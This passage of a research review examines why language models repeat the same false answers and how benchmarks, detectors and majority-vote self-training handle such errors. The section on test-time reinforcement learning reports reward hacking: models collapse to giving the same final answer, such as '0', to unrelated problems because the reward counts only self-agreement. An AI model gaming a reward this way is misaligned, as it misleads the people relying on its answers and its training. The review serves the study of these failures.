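Repeated sampling varies only the random seed, whereas Ganesh and colleagues varied the prompt while asking for the same fact. They use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where a model's answer depends on irrelevant features of the prompt. Their main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers. They tested 16 open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the newest from the Llama 3 generation.

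For TruthfulQA, they placed six example questions with answers before each question and shuffled the examples into 50 orders. For Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options into 20 orders. For Wiki-FACTOR, where the model must choose the factually correct continuation of a Wikipedia passage, they used ten automatic paraphrases. The table shows results for three of the models.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity |
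|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1% | 22.9% | 29.0% | 52.3% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 31.0% |

Average accuracy does not show these changes. Across different orders of the options in Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer on three questions in five. The standard deviation of its accuracy was still less than half a percentage point, because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

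The two figures together give a minimum for the share of errors that stay the same under every prompt. GPT-NeoX-20B never changed its answer on 77.1 percent of the TruthfulQA questions. Its average accuracy was 20.1 percent, so it can have been right under all 50 prompts on at most 20.1 percent of the questions. It therefore gave the same wrong answer every time on at least 57 percent of the questions, which is at least 71 percent of its errors. The same calculation gives minimums of 67 percent for Llama2-13B-Chat and 72 percent for Llama3-8B-Instruct. On Med-HALT, the minimum is 26 percent for GPT-NeoX-20B and only 7 percent for Llama2-13B-Chat.

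Ganesh and colleagues conclude that TruthfulQA exposes mostly persistent errors and Med-HALT mostly random ones. That fits the benchmarks' questions, since people repeat popular myths far more often than the details of unusual medical cases. Llama3-8B-Instruct is an exception on Med-HALT, where at least 53 percent of its errors were the same under all 20 orders. It was about as accurate as Llama2-13B-Chat, but its errors were far more consistent. Both models are tuned assistants, so tuning as such can't explain the difference, though the kind of tuning might.

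The contrast between the benchmarks also depends partly on how Ganesh and colleagues changed the prompts. Reordering the answer options affects a model's answers more directly than reordering unrelated examples, because many models are biased towards certain positions. Some of Med-HALT's apparent randomness may therefore come from the shuffling. TruthfulQA's longer list of wrong options, however, contains paraphrases, so a model that switches between two wordings of one myth would count as having changed its answer. That would make its errors look less stable than they are.

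They then tested whether detector scores vary with correctness and with stability. For each of the 16 models, they computed the difference between a detector's average scores on right and wrong answers, then checked whether that difference was consistent across models. They did the same for stable and unstable answers, counting an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt gave the same choice at least 80 percent of the time. The table shows p-values for two of the four detectors. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's wording is under the model.

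| Benchmark | Perplexity, right or wrong | Perplexity, stable or unstable | Self-check, right or wrong | Self-check, stable or unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.899 | below 0.001 | 0.065 | below 0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 0.039 | below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| Med-HALT | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

Across the four detectors and three benchmarks, stable and unstable answers differed significantly in 11 of 12 tests, and right and wrong answers in 6. The paper's summary, that detectors detect consistency and not correctness, fits the TruthfulQA results described earlier but is too strong for the other two benchmarks, each of which had significant results in three of the four correctness tests. On Wiki-FACTOR, the self-check separated right from wrong answers more reliably than stable from unstable ones.

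The detectors are also simpler than their names suggest, and none of the four uses repeated sampling. The self-check is adapted from SelfCheckGPT, but it asks the model only once whether the chosen statement is correct and takes the probability of "Yes". The results therefore suggest that the difficulty with popular myths extends beyond consistency across samples to other signals of confidence. Each test compares 16 pairs of averages, so a low p-value shows that the models tend to differ in the same direction. A detector could produce that result and still be nearly useless on individual answers.

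Multiple choice limits all of these findings. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that people usually ask models open questions, and say they chose multiple choice to avoid using a second model as a grader. A list of options shows the myth to a model that might not have produced it unprompted, and forces the model to choose. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2025) reports that models may treat several options as correct and pick the least bad one, in which case a stable choice need not reflect a stable belief. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends letting the model answer freely and having another model compare its answer with a reference. This method changed the rankings of several models considerably.

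### SimpleQA and how often frequent answers are right

For SimpleQA, a free-answer benchmark, Wei and colleagues had human trainers write 4,326 questions with short, undisputed answers, such as the name of the woman a British linguist married in 1985. Most of the questions concern obscure facts, so based on Kalai and colleagues' argument, we should expect many scattered guesses and few shared myths.

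However, the selection method favours stable errors. A trainer could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. If each answer is an independent sample, a question the models always get wrong passes every time, one they get right 75 percent of the time passes in 68 percent of cases, and one they get right 95 percent of the time passes in 19 percent. As with TruthfulQA, the failure rate is measured on deliberately difficult questions.

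Wei and colleagues used the questions to test whether a model's agreement with itself indicates knowledge. They asked several OpenAI models each question 100 times at a temperature of 1, took the most frequent answer and compared its frequency with its accuracy. For every model, more frequent answers were more often right. The best calibrated was o1-preview, an early reasoning model, whose accuracy roughly matched the frequency of its most common answers. The confidence that models stated as a percentage was much less reliable and consistently too high.

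This is good evidence that agreement tracks accuracy on obscure facts, although even a perfectly calibrated model makes some stable errors. The grouping method may also make the models look better calibrated than they are. Wei and colleagues treated answers as the same only if their text matched, so "Paris" and "Paris, France" would count as two answers. Grouping by meaning would raise the frequencies without changing accuracy much, and o1-preview might then look overconfident.

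Short questions leave out much of what people use models for. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions both alone and inside longer requests. A model that correctly gives Einstein's birth date when asked for it may get it wrong when writing about his life. They also found that one wrong answer sometimes made the next answer more likely to be wrong. Ten matching replies to a short question are therefore weak evidence of what the model will write in an essay.

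### Scores that penalise confident errors

SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so it can distinguish a model that guesses from one that abstains. Its headline figure, the F-score, partly hides this difference. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In 2024, GPT-4o scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.4 versus 35.0), although it answered 61 percent of the questions incorrectly, compared with 36 percent for Claude.

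The following year, Google researchers released *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions. They tested 13 models without access to search. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score, at 55.6, followed by GPT-5 at 52.3. With search tools, performance was nearly perfect, so the answers could be looked up.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks, like the training reward in *Honesty over Accuracy*, penalize wrong answers but not abstentions. Each question would state a confidence threshold t above which the model should answer, and the penalty for a wrong answer would be t/(1 − t). The table applies penalties of 1 and 3, which correspond to thresholds of 50 and 75 percent, to the published SimpleQA Verified results per 100 questions.

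| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 | −80.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | −28.2 | −153.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 2.9 | −29.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | −5.8 | −52.0 |

With a penalty of 3, Claude Opus 4 scores highest of these five models because it abstains most, but a model that refused every question would beat them all with a score of 0. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody had told the models about a penalty, but it shows how much a model's apparent reliability relative to others depends on the scoring rule.

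These results are from September 2025, before all the leading models of late 2026. Comparable 2026 scores for short factual questions are hard to find, so it is unclear how much the newest models have reduced confident errors. The published results also don't show how many errors were stable, because a benchmark that grades one answer per question scores a stable false belief the same as a wrong guess. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask each question several times, as Wei and colleagues did for their calibration test.

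### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

Some answers that look like stable errors are correct, but a faulty answer key marks them wrong. The benchmarks' own checks show how common faulty keys are.

For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues asked one outside researcher to choose between a true and a false reference answer on 100 questions, and another to answer 250 questions freely. The first disagreed with the answer key on 7 percent of the questions, and 6 percent of the second's answers counted as false. Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these mismatches were the researchers' own hasty mistakes. They revised 43 questions and estimated that careful readers would still dispute 2 to 6 percent of the key.

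Some disputes concern what a question means. Llama3-8B-Instruct's stable error about American Nobel laureates depends on whether Fermi, who became a US citizen, counts as "from America", which better training on facts wouldn't settle.

Wei and colleagues audited SimpleQA by giving 1,000 of its questions to a third trainer who had not seen the answer key. The automatic grader marked 56 of the trainer's answers as wrong. Of these, 15 were grading mistakes, 7 were incomplete answers and 6 contradicted the trainer's cited source. The remaining 28 pointed to real faults in the benchmark, so Wei and colleagues put its error rate at about 3 percent. For one question, reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Another asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which had been on display there in two different years.

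Haas and colleagues found a higher rate when they built the verified version. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, they checked the remaining 1,218 questions against the original sources and the answers of several models with search. They removed 101 non-numerical questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and 44 numerical ones whose sources didn't agree with the answer key to within 5 percent. These removals make up 12 percent of the 1,218, not counting questions they kept after correcting the answers.

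The way Haas and colleagues selected questions probably explains much of the gap between 3 and 12 percent. When choosing which of several similar questions to keep, they preferred those that three leading models had all answered wrongly. A correct answer counts as wrong when the answer key is wrong, so this preference raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and that three models all miss those 30 and 300 of the other 970. If only the questions that all three missed are kept, 30 of the 330, or about 9 percent, have a wrong key.

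Collecting the questions on which a strong model is unanimously wrong concentrates faulty keys in the same way.

Strict grading also marks some nearly correct answers as false. The original SimpleQA grader required numbers to match the answer key to the last digit. It marked a model wrong for answering that 8,333 UN Volunteers had served in 2019 because the key listed 8,282. Haas and colleagues gave each numerical answer an acceptable range, in this case 1 percent either way. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. Removing questions with conflicting sources had already raised it from 54.0 to 56.5.

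*MRI-Eval* has one question that four of the five models missed and only Opus 4.6 answered correctly. The four may share a misconception, or the question may be ambiguous and Opus 4.6 may have read it as its writer intended. Such cases need a human reader because the scores fit both explanations and asking the models again would not show which is right.

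## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

Answer keys are expensive to write and sometimes wrong, so several groups have tried reinforcement learning without them. The model answers each question many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every sample that matches it. Self-consistency decoding uses the same majority vote to choose an answer, but here the vote is also used to train the model.

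Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning, in *TTRL*. "Test-time" means the model trains on the test questions without their answers. Each round has four steps.

1. Sample 64 answers to a question.
2. Extract the final answer from each sample and find the most common one.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample that matches it and 0 to the rest.
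4. Update the model on 32 of the samples so that rewarded answers become more likely, then repeat with the updated model.

As in FISCORE, the update normalises each sample's reward against the rest of its group. The result, the sample's advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

### One question, followed to the end

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a question 60 percent of the time and the right answer 40 percent of the time. The wrong answer wins a majority vote among 15 samples about 79 percent of the time. If nine of the 15 samples are wrong, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each wrong sample then has an advantage of +0.82, and each right one has −1.22. The update therefore makes the wrong answer more likely to win the next vote.

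| Wrong answer's share | Chance that it wins a 15-sample vote | Advantage of wrong samples | Advantage of right samples | Chance that all 15 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0.05% |
| 70% | 95% | +0.65 | −1.53 | 0.5% |
| 80% | 99.6% | +0.50 | −2.00 | 3.5% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | +0.33 | −3.00 | 21% |

When all 15 samples agree, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the question stops affecting training. Until then, the rarer the right answer becomes, the harder training pushes against it. One right answer among 14 wrong ones has an advantage of −3.74, whereas a reward based on the answer key would push strongly towards it.

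Training also makes the error harder to detect. When the model's answers are split 60 to 40, their semantic entropy is 0.67, which a detector could flag. By the end of training, the model always gives the same wrong answer, so the entropy is zero.

Average accuracy can rise even as the model becomes consistently wrong on some questions. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time on 600 questions and 40 percent of the time on another 400, for an average accuracy of 52 percent. If it settles on its initial majority answer to every question, accuracy rises to 60 percent, but it now gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the other 400 questions.

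*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can go wrong. The model's most likely answer may be false, or it may be true but lose by chance. As with self-consistency decoding, more samples help only with the second problem. In this example, increasing the number of samples from 15 to 64 would raise the wrong answer's chance of winning from 79 to about 93 percent.

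### The collapse result

A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states that if training uses gradient ascent to maximize the majority-vote reward, the probability of the answer the model initially finds most likely converges to 1. If that answer is false, the model ends up earning full reward for a falsehood. The size of the answer's initial lead doesn't matter, so this happens whether the model starts with 60% probability on the false answer and 40% on the true one, or 99% and 1%.

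The result is an idealization that assumes the vote always returns y*. When the vote is close, it can return the true answer a few times by chance, and training on those results can shift the model towards the truth. The training objective also includes a penalty, with weight λ, for drifting away from the original model. With a fixed target, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of y* by e^(1/λ). At λ = 1, the odds in the example would rise only from 1.5 to 4.1, a probability of about 80 percent. But researchers commonly set λ to about 0.001, which makes the penalty far too weak to stop the convergence.

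### Early gains and later collapse

Majority-vote rewards often work very well at first. Zuo's group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American high-school math competition, and its accuracy rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. On MATH-500 it rose from 46.7 to 83.4 percent, and the training curve came close to that of a model trained on the true answers. A single answer from the trained model was also right more often than a 64-sample vote by the original model. If training had only made the model settle on its initial majority answer to each question, its accuracy could not have exceeded that of the vote.

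Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the success to "lucky hits," in which an answer gets the correct reward even though the vote picked a wrong answer. On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer only 37 percent of the time, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6 percent of its samples. When a wrong answer wins such a vote, most of the losing answers are also wrong and correctly get no reward.

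Lucky hits depend on the model giving different wrong answers across samples. If the most common answer is wrong and has 17 percent of the samples, the right answer has 5 percent, and other wrong answers have 78 percent, then 78 percent of the rewards are correct, because those other wrong answers earn 0. In the 60–40 example, none of the rewards are correct, because every wrong sample earns 1 and every right sample earns 0.

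Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same Qwen model with a similar reward on three larger sets of problems. On two of them, the model matched the best results of training on true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 competition problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

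Agreement rose sharply just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Because the reward depends only on agreement, a model can go beyond settling on a false answer to one question and earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on science questions came to answer "0" to unrelated problems. On one about a sucrose solution, its reasoning reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams, but it still gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward.

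Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. One is to stop training at the peak, using a small labelled set to find it. Another is to take the votes from the original model instead of the one being trained. The last is to train only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by the answer key or by how strongly the samples agreed.

These measures help against general collapse, but not against a specific false belief that the model holds stably. The original model gives the same false answer every time, and choosing questions by agreement keeps every unanimous error. On a set of popular myths, this method would select the questions that the model most consistently gets wrong.

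### How often the vote is wrong

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of questions on which the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty across three mathematics benchmarks. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), a 64-sample vote by Qwen3-4B-Base was wrong on about 25 percent of MATH-500 and 49 percent of its hardest level. The 37 percent from Zuo's group implies that their model's vote was wrong on 63 percent of AIME 2024 at the start.

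In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 problems, using majority vote to assign rewards, and checked each reward against the true answer. 94.67 percent of the rewards were correct in the first 15 updates and 94.21 percent in the last 15, so the rewards had not become more accurate as the model improved. Of the errors in the last 15 updates, 82 percent were wrong answers that were rewarded (false positives), and the rest were right answers that went unrewarded (false negatives).

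False positives and false negatives occur only when the vote is wrong, so their ratio shows how lopsided the wrong votes were. In that window, the winning wrong answers outnumbered the right ones by more than four to one. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same benchmark, the full run had 27,737 false positives and 1,084 false negatives, a ratio of about 26 to one. About 29 percent of the rewarded samples were wrong. Most of these wrong votes were nearly unanimous, unlike the 60–40 example.

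Majority-vote training raised the same Llama model's accuracy on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, from 12.4 to 49.5 percent. After training, the model gave a right answer at least once in 32 samples on only 50.0 percent of the problems, so it was right almost every time on half the problems and never right on the other half. Training on the true answers brought its accuracy to 88.2 percent, so it could have learned to solve most of the problems it failed. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "correct-answer extinction" for the loss of right answers during such training.

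### Changing how the votes count

Liao and colleagues give more weight to answers that pass an outside check. A second language model turns each sampled solution into a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the sampled answer. In their best setting, a verified answer counts as five votes. If nine of 15 samples are wrong and six are right, verifying two of the right ones gives the correct answer 14 votes, against nine for the wrong samples.

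This beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For instance, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8 percent on AIME 2024 instead of 15.8. A moderately reliable checker, with about 73 percent accuracy, was good enough. A checker with half a billion parameters made the results worse. It often copied the answer it was supposed to test into the program and printed it, which turned the check into another vote for the same answer.

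Shen and colleagues instead train a judge on a limited set of labelled problems, separate from the target questions, with extra weight on cases where the majority is wrong or a minority is right. During the main training, the judge examines the most common answer and, if it rejects that, the second most common. If neither passes, no sample earns a reward. This method improved final accuracy in all nine configurations they tested. In one comparison, training the judge reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52 percent to 18 percent.

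Other remedies use only the model's sampled answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if a strong majority of samples agree on it, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that counting only the most common answer discards information in the spread of answers. These ideas can help when the samples disagree, but not when they all give the same false answer. *JURY-RL* (2026), which uses formal proofs to check the most common answer, also reports steadier test-time training than majority voting.

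### Why wrong votes may do little harm

Wilson and colleagues argue that following one question at a time is misleading. Reinforcement learning adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions, 256 in their main experiment, and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. They estimate that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own samples account for less than 1 percent of the change in its answers and the other questions cause the rest.

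Each adjustment to the model is like an arrow. A hundred arrows of length 1 add up to a length of about 10 if they point in unrelated directions, and 100 if they all point the same way. If correct rewards push the model in a common direction and each wrong vote pushes it in an unrelated one, the wrong votes largely cancel out. Whether the errors line up therefore matters more than how many there are.

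Their formula makes this exact. Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong majority. Let s_e and s_g be the typical sizes of the errors and of the adjustments that true labels would produce, and let ρ_e and ρ_g be the average alignment within each of these groups. As the batch grows, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the true update, approaches

ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g).

If the errors are unrelated, ρ_e is zero and the misdirection vanishes, whatever the error rate. But a larger batch cannot remove misdirection caused by errors that share a direction.

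On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were no more aligned than the adjustments from a random reward. On questions where the majority answer was right, the true adjustments were more than 50 times as aligned as the errors. Wilson's group then compared the total majority-vote update with the update from true labels on five models. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when the directions are identical. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on every model. In the first training batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still favoured the right answer on 82 percent of them.

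In a further test, Wilson's group changed the pattern of label errors while keeping their number the same. They flipped some of the true labels on Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers, either at random or by a rule that penalized the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones.

| Source of the reward | Rewards that differ from the true label | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
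| True labels with random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels with flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels with more flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Random errors left the direction of the update intact, but the same number of errors with a common pattern ruined it. Somewhat more of these patterned errors turned the update away from the truth.

This account also explains how majority-vote training can correct a model's wrong majority answers. Of the 66 hardest MATH-500 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems. That is about three times as many as resampling alone would change. The model's general improvement corrected errors that voting on those problems could not have fixed.

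### The limits of the batch argument

Training with true labels produced a better model than training with majority-vote rewards, even though the updates were similar. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7 percent to 84.5 percent with true labels, but only to 77.2 percent with majority-vote rewards. The errors also accumulated slightly faster across steps than unrelated errors would. Wilson's group trained only one model, for far fewer steps than the DAPO run took to collapse.

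Their comparison of updates also leaves out many stable errors. It includes only the questions on which the model's 16 samples contained both right and wrong answers, 164 of the 256 in the main batch. Leaving out questions with 16 right answers makes no difference, because neither reward has any effect on them. But leaving out questions where all 16 answers are wrong and not identical does matter. When 12 samples share one wrong answer and four give others, the answer key rewards none of them, while the vote rewards the 12. This is how training makes a nearly stable error fully stable, and the cosines of 1 were calculated without these questions.

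Batch size and repetition may explain why the results of the audit by Shen's group look so much worse. Wilson's group estimates that the common direction of the true signal starts to dominate in batches of roughly 40 to 50 questions, and they used 256. The AMC23 runs in *TRUER* used ten questions per update and returned to each of the 40 questions about 30 times. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when training keeps revisiting the same questions, as test-time training usually does. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the DAPO run, which used 16 problems per step, peaked before it had gone through its data once.

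### From mathematics to facts

Nearly all these experiments used mathematics, where a different line of reasoning can expose a mistake. Reasoning can expose some factual errors too. A model could work out from the width of the Great Wall and the distance to the Moon that nobody could see the wall from there. But no calculation shows that Claudette Colvin refused to give up her bus seat before Rosa Parks did. If a model associates the event with Parks, longer reasoning will probably lead back to Parks, and a Python program has nothing to compute, so checking the answer would require a source.

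Lucky hits also become rarer when there are few possible answers. They are impossible on yes-or-no questions, where any answer that differs from a wrong majority is right. Results on questions with few options are consistent with this. Zuo's group found changes of −1.4 to +4.9 points across six models on the four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with gains of 5 to 27 points on AIME 2024. Liao's group used logic puzzles with only four possible answers, in which each of two characters either always lies or always tells the truth. Majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 percent, while adding a logic solver to check the answers raised it to 78.5 percent.

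Factual questions may also benefit less from the rest of the batch. Getting better at algebra helps a model with many problems, but learning what sotorasib targets doesn't help it with the history of the civil rights movement. The true adjustments for factual questions may therefore have less of a common direction, so they would do less to outweigh the wrong votes. Wilson's group didn't measure this, but they expect majority voting to do worst where many people share the same misconceptions.

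Different myths may even push the model in the same direction. TruthfulQA's myths are short and unhedged, so votes for them would reward that style across the whole batch, much like the length rule that ruined the update in the flipping experiment. Researchers could test this by applying the same measurements to a set of misconceptions.

The closest published results on general knowledge do not test majority-vote training on everyday facts. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by majority vote on mathematics and then tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Its score went from 81.3 to 81.9 percent, so the training did no visible harm there.

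Obscure facts pose a different risk from popular myths. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives 64 scattered answers, all wrong, with the most common date appearing three times. The other 61 answers earn nothing, as they should, so 95 percent of the rewards are correct. But the three samples with the most common date each have an advantage of +4.5, and training pushes the model towards that date. If the same date is the most common again in later rounds, an arbitrary guess can become the answer the model gives every time.

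## Signals inside the model that go beyond repeated sampling

If a model has given the same false answer ten times, an eleventh sample is unlikely to help. But a developer can reword the question, ask about related facts, or examine the numbers the model computes before it outputs a word. These checks can help show whether the model gives the false answer however the question is worded or only in reply to one wording. If it answers correctly under other wordings, it already contains what it needs to correct itself; otherwise, it probably needs new information.

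### Rewording the question

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model always says that 3691 is not prime, usually claiming that it is divisible by 7 and 13. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the same model correctly says yes. The paper's method looks for such conflicts in four steps.

1. Have a model write ten rewordings of the question, and discard any that change its meaning.
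2. Get one answer to each rewording.
3. Ask a model whether each new question and answer, taken together, mean the same as the original pair. Score 0 if they do and 1 if they don't.
4. Average the scores. A high average suggests that the original answer is wrong.

The third step compares pairs because rewording a question can reverse the answer. For example, answering "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with answering "yes" to "Does 3691 have other divisors?"

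The table compares this score with ordinary repeated sampling on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. The senator questions ask whether a given state ever had a US senator who attended a given college.

| Questions | AUROC, ten samples of one wording | AUROC, ten rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| Senators | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 |

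The near-perfect scores in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because every number in the first set is prime and the right answer to every senator question is no. If the rewordings only made the model more inclined to call any number prime, the score would be just as high. Including composite numbers would have exposed such a bias. The gain of about seven points on the open questions is a better measure of what rewording adds.

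When a model answers two wordings of a question differently, the conflict also doesn't show which answer is right. And some false answers stay the same when the question is reworded. For example, GPT-3 generated the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory in response to both versions of a TruthfulQA question.

### Errors that another wording can undo

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tried to count how many errors persist when the question is asked differently. They re-asked questions that a model had answered wrongly, using up to 30 rewordings, several instructions and five decoding settings. If any combination produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

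Kim and colleagues called an error a confabulation if no combination produced the right answer and the model never expressed uncertainty. Although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, Farquhar and colleagues used the word for nearly the opposite, an arbitrary answer that can change with the random seed. "Persistent error" is a less confusing name for what Kim's group described, because no change of wording or seed removes it.

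A model makes a persistent error if it is wrong every time, even if its wrong answers differ. A model that invents a new function for the protein STARD10 at each attempt makes a persistent error but not a self-consistent one, while a model that always says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon makes both. The model that always denied 3691 was prime made a self-consistent error under one wording, but the error disappeared under another.

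Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62 percent of the errors were semantic illusions, 36 percent were persistent, and in the other 2 percent the model expressed uncertainty at least once. When the instructions also said to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of illusions barely changed, at 64 percent, but persistent errors fell to 4 percent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 percent. Most of the persistent errors were therefore on questions where the model would express uncertainty at least once if given that option. The 4 percent that stayed persistent come closest to falsehoods that a model holds in every context.

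The share of illusions probably overstates how much the models knew. For the median question in this group, Gemma answered correctly under only 17 percent of the rewordings and Llama under 13 percent, so a vote across wordings would usually have kept the error. Lucky guesses can also count as knowledge, because ten rewordings, three instructions and five decoding settings give a model 150 attempts at each question. If it had a 2 percent chance of guessing right on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once on 95 percent of questions. Real attempts aren't independent, which lowers that figure, but the test still doesn't distinguish a rare success from a fact the model knows.

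Illusions are easier to fix than persistent errors. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, giving them only the original question. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30 percent of the illusions they flagged, but only 2 to 4 percent of the persistent errors. When the model could answer "I don't know" but still gave a persistent error, these methods missed it half the time. The uncertainty signals read from the model's internal state were the best at detecting persistent errors.

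### Checking the neighbouring facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, asked the model about related facts instead of rewording the same question. They started from 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they placed misleading context before the questions, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent. In one case, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after seeing other agents agree on that name.

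Xu and colleagues proposed a score that combines the target question with m questions about related facts:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of samples that answer the target question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding shares for its neighbours. If a model always gets the target right and gets its three neighbours right 100, 90 and 40 percent of the time, the score is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. If the model never gets one of the neighbours right, the score is zero.

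They built a set of 2,000 questions with about eight neighbours each, and kept those that a model had answered correctly in every sample. Because the samples always agreed, agreement could not predict which answers would change under pressure, but the neighbour score partly could. When simulated peers argued for a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 16 percent on the 35 percent of questions with the highest neighbour scores and by 26 percent on the 35 percent with the lowest. For a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, the drops were 11 and 23 percent.

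These results concern how firmly a model holds a true answer. The score needs an answer key, and it gives zero to any answer that is always false, however well that answer fits the model's other answers. To look for falsehoods without a key, a developer would have to check whether neighbouring answers contradict the target. This might work for the Great Wall, since a model that repeats the myth may still give the Wall's width and the Moon's distance correctly. It would probably work less well for the Rosa Parks error, because a model could describe Parks's life accurately without contradicting it, and only a question about Claudette Colvin would expose the mistake.

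Training can also make a model more consistent across contexts. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it had got wrong, then trained it to give the same answers when related or distracting text came before the question. Its accuracy under pressure averaged 60.6 percent, compared with 33.4 percent for the best alternative. But the model learns to match the answers of a frozen earlier version of itself, whether or not they are true. Xu and colleagues warn that the method could be misused to make false information resistant to correction.

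### Raw scores instead of probabilities

Other methods look at the calculation behind an answer. When a model converts its raw token scores, called logits, into probabilities, it keeps only the differences between the scores. Suppose two competing tokens score 20 and 15 on one question, and 8 and 3 on another. The leading token has a probability of 99.3 percent on both, so no measure based on probability can distinguish the two questions.

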